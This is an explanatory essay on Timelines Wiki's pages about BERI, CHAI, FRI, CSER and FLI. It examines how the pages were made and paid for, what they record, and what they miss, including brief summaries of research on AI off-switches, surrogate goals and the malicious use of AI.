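# Timelines Wiki's timelines of five existential-risk organizations: BERI, CHAI, FRI, CSER and FLI

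## What is Timelines Wiki, and how does it make a page about an organization?

Timelines Wiki is a website that presents the history of a subject as a table of dated events. Its subjects include global health, technology startups, foundations and the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good. Five of its pages cover small organizations that work on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects:

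- The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a non-profit that supports other groups working on existential risk, for example by giving technical and administrative help to academics who study AI safety.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, that aims to ensure AI systems benefit humans.
- The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) began in 2013 as a research group concerned with s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.
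- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which belongs to Cambridge University, studies threats to humanity's survival.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others founded in 2014, funds research, holds conferences and campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, AI above all.

Issa Rice hosts the site and wrote the first versions of four of the five pages, all except FLI's. Vipul Naik, who also created a public database of charitable donations, pays for the hosting and for much of the writing. In *Portfolio of Issa Rice*, Rice takes credit for only a small fraction of the site's timelines and thinks Sebastian Sanchez, another contributor, wrote most of them.

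Rice argues that writing a timeline is a good first step into an unfamiliar topic. The writer can read sources in any order and still produce a chronological account. He likens it to due diligence, and thinks many people stay confused about a subject because they start without learning the basic events. As an example, he describes answering a question about the history of the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches reasoning skills, using a timeline he had already written and some searching. The person who builds the timeline gets much of this benefit, which may be why some of the pages look more like research notes than reference articles.

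Secondary accounts date the site's start to March 2017, and first-hand payment records support that date. Vipul Naik's website lists payments to each contractor by task, and it shows none to Rice for Timelines Wiki before that month. Naik paid Rice $200 for "content migration" in March 2017 and $155 for creating pages in April. Rice had already written timelines for Wikipedia, earning $420 from them in April 2016. Presumably he migrated some of that earlier work.

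### The parts of a page

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* shows the format most clearly. The page starts with a one-sentence description of the organization, followed by the "big picture", a short table that divides the history into periods and summarizes each. BERI's table has one line, for 2017. Rice set up the big picture table on the FRI and CSER pages but never filled it in.

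The full timeline follows, with columns for year, month and date, event type, and details. Readers can sort the table by event type, a label such as Financial, Legal or Staff, to group all the grants or all the hires. Sorting breaks the chronological order, so writers try to make each row understandable on its own.

Notes below the table cover who wrote the page, where to find the funding record, what is missing, and how to update the page. These notes are patchy, though in principle they are the most useful lines on the page for deciding how far to trust it. For BERI, Rice thought that "most public information should be covered". In Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, he left the heading on missing material empty. He entered a single event in *Timeline of Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, and the list of things to add or check beneath it has a dozen items.

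The references come last, and most include the date the writer retrieved the source. These dates show when someone did the research, which can differ a good deal from the dates in the rows. Rice retrieved the sources for BERI's first 19 rows on 8 and 9 February 2018 and those for the last three on 12 April. The page therefore comes from two short periods of work, and the absence of later events suggests that nobody looked for them.

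### Which events get a row

Timelines Wiki's *Inclusion criteria for full timeline in timelines* describes how the wiki's editors choose events. They want rows that an organization would never include in its own history, which tends to begin with its launch and go on to its achievements. They also look for "firsts": the registration of the website, the first blog post, the start of a mailing list, the organization's first mention of a topic it later published on. The timeline of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has rows for early blog posts in which its staff were still refining ideas that guided them years later.

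Anyone can check firsts of this kind against a domain registry or the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. In Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, for instance, Rice dated FRI's domain to 30 August 2013, the creation date in the registry. But for BERI's domain he cited only the date of an update to the registry entry, so he wrote that the purchase "possibly" happened around then.

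Staff changes and grants pose the opposite problem, because they are easy to find and there can be hundreds of them. The editors worry that such rows will make the meaningful ones hard to find. Their standard varies by organization. If a foundation seldom gives money, each grant may reveal something, but for the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation they set a minimum of $50 million per grant. Complete lists fit better in Org Watch, a sister site that tracks people joining and leaving organizations, and in Naik's donations database. A timeline should include only the more important staff changes, and only donations that are large enough to affect the organization or that matter for another reason, such as the donor's published reasoning.

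The editors also limit the size of a table. They suggest thinking about stopping at 300 rows and set a soft upper bound of 500, beyond which they would split the page. They chose these limits because people can only take in so much, and because browsers and the wiki's editing software can't conveniently handle very large pages. The five tables are far smaller. CSER's has one row, CHAI's 11, FRI's 19, BERI's 22 and FLI's 50, so rules for trimming long tables do little to explain why these are short.

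The editors tell writers who draw on books or press coverage to prefer events that several sources identify. This was hard to do for groups this small. Rice noted that BERI had little external coverage, which left its own blog and reports as the main sources. Relying on an organization's blog also makes it harder to meet the aim of recording what the organization would leave out about itself, since a writer will mostly find what it chose to publish.

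Even well-chosen rows can lack context, so Timelines Wiki's *Timeline coherence and editorial vision* recommends "prelude" rows about the time before the subject existed. These might cover earlier visions of it, competing efforts, feasibility studies, or the lives of its creators where they explain the founding. For the period after the founding, the editors suggest adding a few events from the wider field, so that an outside change doesn't seem sudden when it affects the organization. They also like an occasional surprising row, provided it later proves justified. Their example is an early row in the timeline of Bay Area Rapid Transit, the San Francisco region's rail system, on Emperor Norton and his proclamation about a tube under the bay.

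Of the five pages, only FRI's has much of a prelude, with a few rows on the writer Brian Tomasik's essays from 2006 onward. CHAI's page begins with the center's launch, and FLI's begins with the institute's founding.

The written rules are also newer than most of these pages. The text on inclusion criteria cites a threshold as of 30 August 2022, more than four years after Rice wrote the pages on BERI, CHAI, FRI and CSER. The domain rows show that he was already looking for firsts in 2018. Nobody seems to have updated the four pages to meet the later standard.

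### Why counting rows misleads

According to Timelines Wiki's *Representativeness of events in timelines*, counting a timeline's rows usually can't answer questions such as when BERI was busiest or how its activity compares with CHAI's. Writers build a timeline by reading a source, adding whatever has a date, following the references, running some searches and repeating. Events that are easy to find and have a definite date are therefore overrepresented. A grant with an announcement, for example, is more likely to get a row than a slow change in what a research group thinks is important.

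The exception is a page that lists every instance of something. Rice's timeline of publications by the researcher Carl Shulman was meant to include all the nontrivial ones up to the time of writing, so a reader could use it to see in which years Shulman published most. For everything else, the writers run no formal tests and rely on rules of thumb, such as asking experts what is missing or merging in similar lists.

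Comparing two pages is worse, because authors differ on what deserves a row and organizations differ on what counts as a publication. Pages are also at different stages of completion. CSER has a single row because Rice stopped there, so it doesn't show how much the centre had done. A more prolific organization can also end up with fewer publications listed. If an organization has published a handful of reports, a writer can include them all, but if it has published thousands, with no sign of which ones matter, the writer may give up and include none. This happened with two American think tanks. The Niskanen Center's page has all its major publications from its early years, while the first version of the page on the much more prolific Ludwig von Mises Institute left publications out.

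### What a page costs

The table gives the payments listed on Vipul Naik's website for three of the five pages. It also includes the page on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research group that Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024, and two later timelines by Rice for comparison.

| Page | Payer | Date of payment | Amount | Rows | Price per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
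| BERI | Vipul Naik | 9 February 2018 | $50 | 19 | $2.63 |
| FHI | Alex Flint | 18 March 2018 | $300 | 150 | $2.00 |
| CHAI | Vipul Naik | 10 May 2018 | $30 | 11 | $2.73 |
| FRI | Vipul Naik | 16 July 2018 | $50 | 19 | $2.63 |
| Effective altruism | Vipul Naik | 9 June 2022 | $210 | 75 | $2.80 |
| Private foundations | Vipul Naik | 11 August 2022 | $18 | 15 | $1.20 |

The four payments from 2018 come to between $2.00 and about $2.70 per row. For the page on effective altruism, the ledger also shows that Rice spent 20 hours on 75 rows, or 16 minutes per row to find, check, write up and cite the event. If he worked at the same speed in 2018, BERI's page took him about five hours, CHAI's about three and FHI's about forty. These estimates extrapolate from one page and could easily be off by a factor of two. Still, they suggest that each of the smaller pages took about an afternoon, and that interviews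 or archival research were unlikely at that rate of pay.

Naik spent more on Rice's time than these sums show. In February 2018, Rice received a $1,500 stipend on top of $425 for that month's tasks. The price per row is better read as a measure of the effort the two thought a page deserved.

Payment by the row may also add to the bias toward easily dated events, since those are the quickest to write up. A page's length also depended on whether the writer stayed interested. The plan for the private foundations page was 60 rows for $90, but Rice lost interest after the first 15. He lost interest in the effective altruism page too, and left it for a while before handing it over.

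The larger budget for FHI's page went into more rows, since the price per row was if anything lower than for BERI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, which later editing has extended to the institute's closure, has 12 rows on the years before FHI existed, starting with Bostrom's birth in 1973. Unlike the four smaller pages by Rice, it also lists criteria for including each type of event: all websites, all research fellows, donations over roughly $10,000, and only the most notable publications. Readers can use this list to tell whether a missing event didn't happen or the writer left it out on purpose. Even so, the page includes a warning that many questions are still "difficult or impossible to answer" from it.

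There is little information about payment for the other two pages. CSER's page has the standard line saying that funding information is available, but it is unclear whether Naik paid anything for it, and at the going rate one row would have earned Rice less than three dollars. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* lists no author and has no notes on how it was built or funded. Its references give 16 November 2024 as the retrieval date, and Rice received no pay for creating timeline pages in 2023, 2024 or the first half of 2025. Sanchez is the most likely author, given how much of the site he wrote, but that is a guess.

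BERI paid Rice $593.85 in July and August 2019, at $15 an hour, to help FHI with recruitment under a collaboration between the two organizations. The payment gives no reason to distrust what he wrote on the BERI page, because the work was unrelated to Timelines Wiki and he had last added to the page more than a year earlier.

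## What do the pages on BERI and CHAI record?

Timelines Wiki has 22 rows on BERI, covering January 2017 to April 2018. Rice labelled 11 of them Financial, four Technical, three Philosophy, two Legal and none Staff, and left two unlabelled. The rows mostly record money that BERI received and paid out when it was very young, so the sums are worth checking against its later tax returns.

### BERI's first year

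BERI incorporated in February 2017. The Internet Archive first saved BERI's website on 17 March, and its first blog post dates from 12 September. BERI's founder, Andrew Critch, was on leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that does mathematical research on AI safety.

Critch asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from the effective altruism movement, for $50,000 to support BERI. The fund's *March 2017* (2017) report explained that BERI, as a non-profit outside any university, could help several organizations and move faster than a university would allow. The fund had only $14,838.02 at the time and gave all of it, and other donors made up the difference.

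Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, reasoned similarly when it gave BERI $403,890 in July. Its staff thought academic institutions often struggle to be flexible. The grant allowed BERI to hire contractors and part-time staff to help CHAI. BERI had already done web development and event coordination for the center, and might later supply research engineers, software developers or illustrators.

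In its proposal, BERI (2017) had asked for exactly this sum, and possibly $245,810 more to expand. It described its work as administrative, logistical and technical support, with financial support only "occasionally". Within months, though, BERI announced two grants programs, one in September and an experimental one for computing on 1 December. That December, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave the grants program about $5 million. The Casey and Family Foundation and an anonymous donor each gave $100,000 for BERI to use as it liked. BERI, a service organization for academics, thus ended its first year with about twelve times as much money for grants as Open Philanthropy had given it for services. Rice recorded each step. His summary of 2017 in the big picture table mentions both grants programs but leaves out Tallinn's donation and the work for CHAI.

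Rice dated these rows a little inconsistently. He put the Long-Term Future Fund's grant at 20 April, when a forum post announced it, though the fund had paid on 21 March. He dated Open Philanthropy's grant by the month of the award, though the write-up came out in December. A month's difference seldom matters, but neighboring rows may be in the wrong order.

Two of the remaining rows cover smaller activities. In November, BERI held one "meet-and-greet" in Berkeley and another online. In December, it commissioned Michael Keenan to work on a tool that converts Google Docs files to Markdown, a plain-text format that many blogs use. This is one of the few rows that show BERI doing technical work, though the tool seems trivial next to a $5 million donation.

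### Critch on "deserving trust"

The three Philosophy rows start with a post Critch published on his personal blog on 2 February 2017, the month BERI incorporated. He used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, to explain what he meant by "deserving trust".

In the puzzle, a predictor who is almost always right offers you two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to leave the $1,000, and nothing if not. The contents can't change once you start choosing, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the second. Yet people who leave the $1,000 nearly always end up much richer than people who take both boxes. Critch also used a variant with transparent boxes, where you can see the million before you choose and leaving the $1,000 looks even stranger.

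The link to trust is probably that the predictor is like someone deciding whether to rely on you, the million is what they hand over, and the $1,000 is what you could gain by letting them down afterwards. You deserve their trust if you would leave the $1,000 even with the million already in your hands, whether or not you would be caught taking it. Critch subtitled his second post, from 20 May, "It's not about reputation". He ended it by explaining that his work could have sweeping consequences, and he wanted to know for himself that it deserved "the implicit trust of the societies and institutions" behind it.

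The label "Philosophy" fits the two posts on decision theory and ethics, but the third row shows why they belong in BERI's history. On 19 October, Critch published a post on BERI's blog about growth, ethics and responsiveness, and its section on ethics refers back to both earlier posts. Rice had traced BERI's stated ethics to an idea that predates its website, which is the kind of "first" the wiki's editors look for. He wasn't sure what position Critch held in February, and wrote that Critch was "at this time or would become" the executive director. These may be the best rows on the page, since a reader could go through every grant BERI made without learning what they record.

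### Adding up BERI's grants

Rice gave an amount for nine grants that BERI made:

| Recipient | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $100,000 (December 2017), $800,000 (January 2018), $100,000 (February or March 2018) | $1,000,000 |
| MIRI | $100,000 (September 2017), $100,000 (December 2017) | $200,000 |
| FLI | $100,000 (September 2017), $50,000 (October 2017) | $150,000 |
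| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $20,000 (November 2017), $5,000 (February or March 2018) | $25,000 |
| All | | $1,375,000 |

CFAR, which teaches people to reason, received $1 million, or 73% of the money. Of that, $800,000 went toward buying a permanent venue, which is 58% of everything in the table, and another $100,000 was for LessWrong 2.0, a rebuilt version of an online forum. CFAR's large share is therefore weak evidence that teaching people to reason was BERI's main cause. The total excludes the computing grants, because Rice had no amounts for them.

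The grants Rice listed for 2017 total $470,000, which is consistent with BERI's accounts. Civic Intelligence's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which republishes figures from tax returns, puts BERI's spending that year at $668,662. The remaining $199,000 or so had to cover staff, contractors and everything else, so Rice is unlikely to have missed a large grant. He may have counted one grant to MIRI twice, since the two he listed are the same size, but BERI spent enough that year to have made both. MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) confirms that BERI was among the largest donors to its 2017 fundraiser, which raised $2.5 million from 341 donors, but doesn't settle whether the September grant was separate.

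The total is much less useful for 2018. BERI spent $3,839,522 that year, and the page's three grants come to $905,000, or 24% of that. Impala's grants database entry, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, lists $1.7 million in BERI grants to CFAR, while the page lists $1.0 million. Intellispect's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists 18 grants worth $5,923,837 from 2018 onward. Both databases combine several years, so they don't show that Rice got any figure wrong, only that the $1,375,000 total is a minimum for what BERI had announced by early 2018 and a poor guide to its later giving. The total also excludes the free services that were BERI's original purpose.

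The page lists about $5.65 million in donations to BERI for 2017, but BERI's tax return shows revenue of $8,278,780. The page therefore doesn't account for roughly $2.6 million, almost a third of the year's income. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which later took over some of this work, Tallinn's donations paid for BERI's grants to organizations. BERI was making such grants three months before his December gift, so he may well have given an earlier sum that Rice didn't know about. Other donors, or a different final value for the December gift, could also explain the gap. Rice couldn't check his figures against the return in February 2018, because charities file their returns after the year ends. He also didn't mention that Tallinn co-founded FLI, which received $150,000 from the program.

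### The Support Fund and BAXCI

In January 2018 BERI's founders incorporated a second body, the BERI Support Fund. Rice wrote that it "creates more oversight of grant making (how?)". He seems to have taken the claim from BERI's announcements and been unable to work out what it meant. Leaving the question on the page is good practice, and more rows would benefit from similar questions.

According to the fund's first tax return, which Civic Intelligence also republishes, the fund was a "supporting organization", a charity that exists to help another one. BERI could appoint most of the fund's three-person board. The fund's governing documents allowed it to support only groups that none of its donors controlled. In principle, then, a second board would look at grants, and donors couldn't send money through the fund to organizations they controlled.

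The second board wasn't very separate, though. The return lists all three members as independent, but Critch was the fund's president, a related organization also paid its treasurer, and BERI did most of the administrative work. In 2018, the fund's first year, it received property worth $1,532,801, sold it at a small loss and spent $3,984 on office expenses. It started some grant investigations but finished none, and it made no grants.

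The last row is from 7 April 2018, when BERI announced the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative (BAXCI). Anna Salamon of CFAR managed it and joined BERI as a volunteer. Rice noted that the announcement had no specific plans for activities. BERI's 2022 return, as reproduced by Intellispect, shows that BERI closed the Support Fund that year and passed BAXCI's remaining money to another organization for a similar program. That money was probably the $70,125 that BERI gave CFAR in 2022 for Lightcone Infrastructure, the team that runs LessWrong.

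### CHAI's eleven rows

The page on CHAI is half as long as BERI's and starts earlier. It records the center's launch in August 2016 and a $5.6 million grant from Open Philanthropy the same month. The grant is the page's only Financial row and was nearly fourteen times what Open Philanthropy gave BERI a year later.

Four rows are publications, including an annotated bibliography from December 2016 and two research papers for which Rice gave only the title, authors and upload date. In "The Off-Switch Game", Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell modelled a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a human decide whether it should go ahead. If *U* is the action's value to the human and switching off is worth zero, a rational human will allow the action only when *U* is positive. A robot that is unsure what the human wants therefore has a reason to leave its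 off switch working, because deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)] on average, which is never less than max(E[*U*], 0), the best the robot can do alone.

"Should Robots be Obedient?", by Smitha Milli and three of the same authors, drops the assumption that the human always chooses well. A robot that works out what a person really wants can then do better than one that follows every order. But it performs worse if it is wrong about what the person cares about, so the authors suggest erring on the side of obedience. The second paper limits the first, which a reader can't tell from two titles six months apart. Rice cited the same review of AI safety charities on the Effective Altruism Forum for both papers, which may be why the timeline includes these two and not others.

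CHAI held its first annual workshop on 5 and 6 May 2017. The timeline lists the second as "planned" for 28 and 29 April 2018. Rice based that row on a February copy of CHAI's website, although he was still looking up sources for the page on 11 May, almost two weeks after the planned dates. He also compared two archived copies of the site from April and noticed that CHAI had changed its logo.

The fourth publication is the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of AI safety research that Rohin Shah announced on 9 April 2018. It grew out of internal emails for CHAI, and Rice noted that he couldn't tell whether the public version was still CHAI's or Shah's own. It seems to have been Shah's. Rice cites Shah's website, and CHAI has published a separate newsletter about itself since 2017, which it introduces on a page that doesn't mention Shah's. The first issue of CHAI's newsletter would have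 made a good row, because it falls within the page's period and starting a mailing list is another of the editors' "firsts".

### What connects the two pages

The two Staff rows on CHAI's page are for Rosie Campbell, who came from the BBC's research department in October 2017 to be assistant director, and Critch, who became CHAI's first research scientist in March 2018. Critch had taken leave from MIRI to help launch both CHAI, a university center, and BERI, the non-profit that Open Philanthropy paid to assist it. He kept both roles for a while. The Support Fund's return lists him as working an average of 7.7 hours a week for related organizations in 2018, which presumably means BERI.

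Neither page covers all of this. The $403,890 grant appears only on BERI's page, although much of the help it paid for was to go to CHAI. Critch's new job appears only on CHAI's page, although he had founded BERI and the job affected how much time he had for it.

### What is missing

Rice's note that "most public information should be covered" was roughly right for BERI when he wrote it. The page has only small gaps in the period it covers. It omits FHI's 2017 report that Kyle Scott, one of FHI's core operations staff, was leaving to work at BERI, which would have been the only hire on the page. It also omits a lunch on AI safety that FHI held with BERI's support at a large machine learning conference that December.

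The note is badly out of date. BERI stopped being a major grantmaker soon after the last row, from April 2018, though a reader of the timeline would expect its grants program to keep growing. In the fall of 2018, it ran a competition for individual grants with Tallinn's money. BERI then announced that other groups would take over the grants it had been making to organizations with his donations. In 2019 it gave about $2 million to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes applications and helps donors choose between them.

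BERI went back to helping researchers, at first still mainly those at CHAI. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists $250,000 in January 2019 for machine learning engineers to work with the center. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists another $705,000 over two years from Open Philanthropy that November. With the 2017 grant, the total for the collaboration is nearly $1.36 million, but only the first $403,890 has a row. Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 to help BERI find new groups to work with. In December 2020, CHAI (2020) announced $799,000 for itself and $247,000 for BERI's work with it, both from the fund that BERI had helped start the year before.

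The largest change came with ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1,008,127 for the program's second cohort in April 2022, according to Longterm Wiki. By 2023 MATS accounted for $3.7 million of BERI's $6.2 million in program spending, and both of its co-directors were on BERI's payroll. BERI spent about $31 million in total from 2017 to 2024, according to Civic Intelligence's figures, so the grants Rice listed amount to around 4% of its spending. BERI says on its 2026 home page that it has supported more than 105 research groups and projects. An editor could update the timeline using BERI's annual reports for 2020 to 2023, which are listed on its *Transparency* page.

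CHAI's page is missing just as much, though Rice never claimed it was complete. It stops before Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), which took the center's ideas to a general audience. Russell's *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (2023) covers a single year, in which CHAI's students published 32 papers. The whole timeline includes two research papers. CHAI researchers also found a simple strategy that beat Go programs far stronger than any human player. In October 2022 the center held its first government-funded workshop, which 51 people attended. In the report, Russell calls his involvement "instrumental" in the European Union's decision to class recommender systems as high-risk in its AI Act. This is CHAI's judgment of its own influence, so it would need an outside source before being added to the timeline.

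The collaboration between BERI and CHAI was still receiving funding in 2024. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists a $365,000 grant from FLI for the collaboration that year, more than twice what BERI had given FLI in 2017.

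## What do the pages on FRI and CSER record?

FRI's page has 19 rows and CSER's has one. The latest event on each page is a publication from 20 February 2018, and Rice retrieved the sources for those two rows a day apart.

### FRI's early history

The rows on FRI begin in June 2006, seven years before it was founded in 2013, when Brian Tomasik posted a collection of essays on utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever most increases happiness and reduces suffering. According to Timelines Wiki, he renamed the collection "Essays on Reducing Suffering" in 2008. These early rows suggest that FRI began as one writer's project on suffering, and that its name and his colleagues came later.

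On 11 July 2013, Tomasik started a Facebook poll on what to call an organization that would research future suffering. Rice dates FRI's founding to the same month, so FRI may not have had a settled name until late August, when its domain first appears in the registry. Tomasik left his job at Microsoft in October to focus on research, and the Internet Archive first saved FRI's website in April 2014. Two more domains date from the fall of 2014, one for Tomasik's own essays and one for an FRI blog called Crucial Considerations.

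Four of the 19 rows are domain registrations, and another four are FRI's research publications. Rice labelled all the domain rows but none of the publications, so sorting by event type groups the domains together and leaves the publications mixed in with the other unlabelled rows. The earliest FRI publication listed is from September 2016, though a research group with a website and a blog probably published something in its first three years.

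The only row for 2015 is about FLI's first round of AI safety grants. Rice wrote that one grantee, Kaj Sotala, "is at FRI". Sotala worked there by July 2017, but the present tense doesn't show whether he had already joined when FLI chose its grantees. The row also gives no amount, so it is poor evidence that FLI funded FRI.

### The ideas behind the publications

Rice credited Max Daniel, then FRI's executive director, with introducing s-risks in a June 2017 talk in Boston. Rice also noticed that a September 2016 paper by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor "seems to already mention s-risks". Its title, "Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering", contains the idea, so Daniel's talk probably brought it to a wider audience rather than introducing it.

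Althaus and Gloor were responding to people who worried about the long-term future and focused mostly on ensuring humanity's survival. A civilization that spread through space could contain far more suffering than Earth ever has, for instance in artificial minds, and hardly anyone was working to prevent that. Daniel called s-risks "the worst existential risks" because extinction ends all experience, while an s-risk could lead to an outcome worse than nothing. But s-risks may not all be existential risks. A future with an astronomical amount of suffering might also contain even more happiness, and someone who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering may not regard that future as a loss.

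FRI's page on tranquilism, which Rice dates to July 2017, gives a reason to doubt that happiness can outweigh suffering. On this view, an experience is bad only if it contains a craving for something to change. Someone who is calm and wants nothing to change is missing nothing, even if they could be feeling intense pleasure. Creating a new happy person therefore doesn't make up for someone else's agony. The obvious objection is that many people think a joyful life is better than a merely untroubled one, and would choose it even when they feel no craving.

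Caspar Oesterheld's "Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making", from August 2017, is the most abstract of the four. Oesterheld argues that a large enough universe probably contains distant agents who reason much as you do but have different values. You can't communicate with or affect them, but your deciding to give some weight to their values is evidence that they are deciding to give some weight to yours.

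As an invented example, suppose you and one such agent can each produce either three units of what you yourselves value or five units of what the other values. Whatever the other does, you get three more units by serving yourself. But if *p* is the probability that the other agent chooses as you do, helping is worth 5*p* to you and serving yourself is worth 3 + 5(1 − *p*), so helping is better once *p* is above 0.8. The same dispute arises in Newcomb's problem. People who take both boxes will say that your choice doesn't affect the other agent's, so what it suggests about the other agent is no reason to help. People who take only one box still need some way to guess what the distant agents value.

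Tobias Baumann's "Using surrogate goals to deflect threats", from February 2018, is more practical. If an AI system cares about people, another system could threaten to harm them unless the first one gives in. Baumann suggests giving the first system an extra goal that nobody else cares about, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere of some odd size. If it minds the sphere as much as it minds harm to people, anyone who wants to threaten it may as well threaten to make the sphere, and no one suffers if they carry out the threat. The strength of the new goal is hard to get right. If the system gives in more easily over spheres than over people, it invites more threats, and if it gives in less easily, the threats target people again.

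### Mike Johnson's criticism

One row covers a 2017 critique of FRI, *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*, by Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that looks for a mathematical description of experience. Johnson argued that FRI's view of consciousness would prevent it from achieving its goal, which he thought was critically important.

The view is functionalism. In the version that Johnson attributed to FRI, consciousness is just what a brain does, and the word "consciousness" is vague in the way "life" is. On this view, there is no hidden fact about where consciousness stops, so people have to decide for themselves where to draw the line, and the same then applies to suffering.

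Johnson made eight objections, and two are the strongest. The first is that people who agree on all this still have no way to settle what can suffer. Tomasik believed that animals suffer a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI whose view of the mind is similar, was confident that they don't. If functionalism can't settle the question for dogs, Johnson saw no chance of it doing so for an AI system or a simulated brain.

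The second objection, which he considered fatal, is that if you shake a bag of popcorn, there is some way to match the positions of the kernels to the steps of a program that simulates torture, and other ways to match them to something harmless. If suffering consists in running the right program, and there is no objective fact about which program an object is running, then there is no answer to whether you just tortured someone.

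A functionalist can reply that the computation comes entirely from whoever matches the kernels to the program. Unlike the popcorn, a computer running the program would also have behaved correctly on a different input. Tomasik had told Johnson something similar, that some interpretations of a physical system are more natural and useful than others. Johnson agreed, and asked FRI to make this idea systematic. That seems a fair request, since the argument needs a rule for choosing between interpretations.

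FRI's staff responded, though the row doesn't mention it. Daniel and Tomasik both read drafts of the post, and Daniel pointed out that "table" is also a vague concept, yet nobody thinks this makes it impossible to talk about tables. Johnson answered that FRI wanted to apply "suffering" to things like simulated brains and video game characters, where ordinary usage gives little guidance.

Speaking only for himself, Sotala wrote in the comments that he worked for FRI but hadn't "been sold on the metaphysics". He doubted that suffering was impossible to define objectively, and none of the three papers he was working on assumed that it was. Another staff member wrote that FRI had employed people who believed consciousness was a real and separate thing, and that since 2016 it hadn't required researchers to share its focus on suffering. One researcher who found tranquilism sensible would still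 much rather see a universe full of happy minds than an empty one. But most of FRI's researchers seem to have leaned toward functionalism, with less support for Tomasik's refusal to draw any sharp boundary around consciousness.

That refusal was also the main point of disagreement in an October 2016 conversation between Tomasik and Luke Muehlhauser, which has its own row. In Open Philanthropy's notes (2016), Muehlhauser held that a system needs certain features, interacting in the right way, to be conscious at all, while Tomasik held that everything fits the concept of consciousness at least slightly.

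Johnson listed five essays as his sources for FRI's views on consciousness, and at least three of them were on Tomasik's personal website. The timeline's early rows show that this website was older than FRI and separate from it. Rice repeats Johnson's framing by summarizing the post as an argument against "FRI's views on consciousness". "Tomasik's views, which many at FRI partly shared" would have been more accurate. Johnson conceded some of this to Sotala, writing that FRI looked more uniform from the outside than it apparently was.

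### From FRI to the Center on Long-Term Risk

On 6 March 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced that it was FRI under a new name, and that it would stop using the brand of its parent organization, the Effective Altruism Foundation. The staff thought the old name was "confusing and grandiose" for a small group that also made grants and gave career advice. They also had a legal reason to change it, because they had moved to London and British law restricts the use of the word "institute". They started from a list of more than 600 ideas, and kept "suffering" out of the name because academics tended to associate it with charity or activism.

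The group had changed its research less than its name. It had a new research director, Jesse Clifton, but its agenda, on cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI, was close to the subject of Baumann's post. By late 2020 the group had about ten full-time equivalent staff (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020), and it was still publishing updates in the summer of 2025.

None of this is on the FRI page. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, which runs to May 2025, has a row for FRI's founding but none for the change of name. Both pages say FRI began in July 2013, but Rice used the same sentence and footnote in each, so their agreement doesn't confirm the date. EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* lists Rice's FRI timeline as further reading, though the timeline stops two years before the center took that name.

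### CSER's only row

CSER's row is for "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a report that CSER wrote with FHI, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for a New American Security and others. The report considered how criminals, states and other attackers might use AI over the following few years. It divided the threats into digital ones, such as automated fraud emails tailored to individual victims; physical ones, such as drone attacks; and political ones, such as surveillance and fake video. It argued mainly that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and so more common, and make new ones possible. It recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers think about misuse before they publish.

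The report was a sensible choice for a row, but it is odd as the only one. It covers the short-term misuse of one technology, while CSER also works on engineered diseases and environmental damage. A reader who knew nothing else about CSER would think it was an AI policy group.

The big picture table above the row is empty. Below the row, Rice's page credits the user Mati Roy with proposing to add milestones, notable events, news, publications and grants, which would apply to any organization. The seven sources listed next are more useful, and include Wikipedia's article on CSER, Vipul Naik's donations database and three annual reviews of AI safety charities. The last of those reviews came out in December 2018, so someone was still adding to the list ten months after the report appeared, without adding any events. The list also includes a suggestion to look through BERI's grants, but none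 of the nine grants listed with amounts on BERI's page went to CSER.

There was plenty to add to the CSER page. In its report on the months up to February 2020, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2020) listed six peer-reviewed papers and six policy reports. One paper described a monthly updated bibliography of existential-risk research. In the bibliography's first ten months, 51 volunteers screened 10,001 abstracts for it, and machine learning did part of the sorting. Another paper reviewed methods for estimating the probability of a catastrophe and found that many estimates in circulation rest on poor versions of those methods. A third modelled the decline of the Western Roman Empire.

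The following six events would be enough for a minimal history, and CSER's page includes only one of them.

| Date | Event | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn found CSER | Neither page, though the AI safety timeline has a launch in July 2013 |
| December 2015 | Cambridge announces the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, CSER's first spin-off | AI safety timeline, with no mention of CSER's part in it |
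| February 2018 | CSER and others publish the report on malicious use | CSER's page |
| Late 2019 or early 2020 | CSER announces a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust and other money to fund its research until 2024 | Neither page |
| February 2020 | A cross-party campaign launches the Future Generations Bill in the British Parliament | Neither page |
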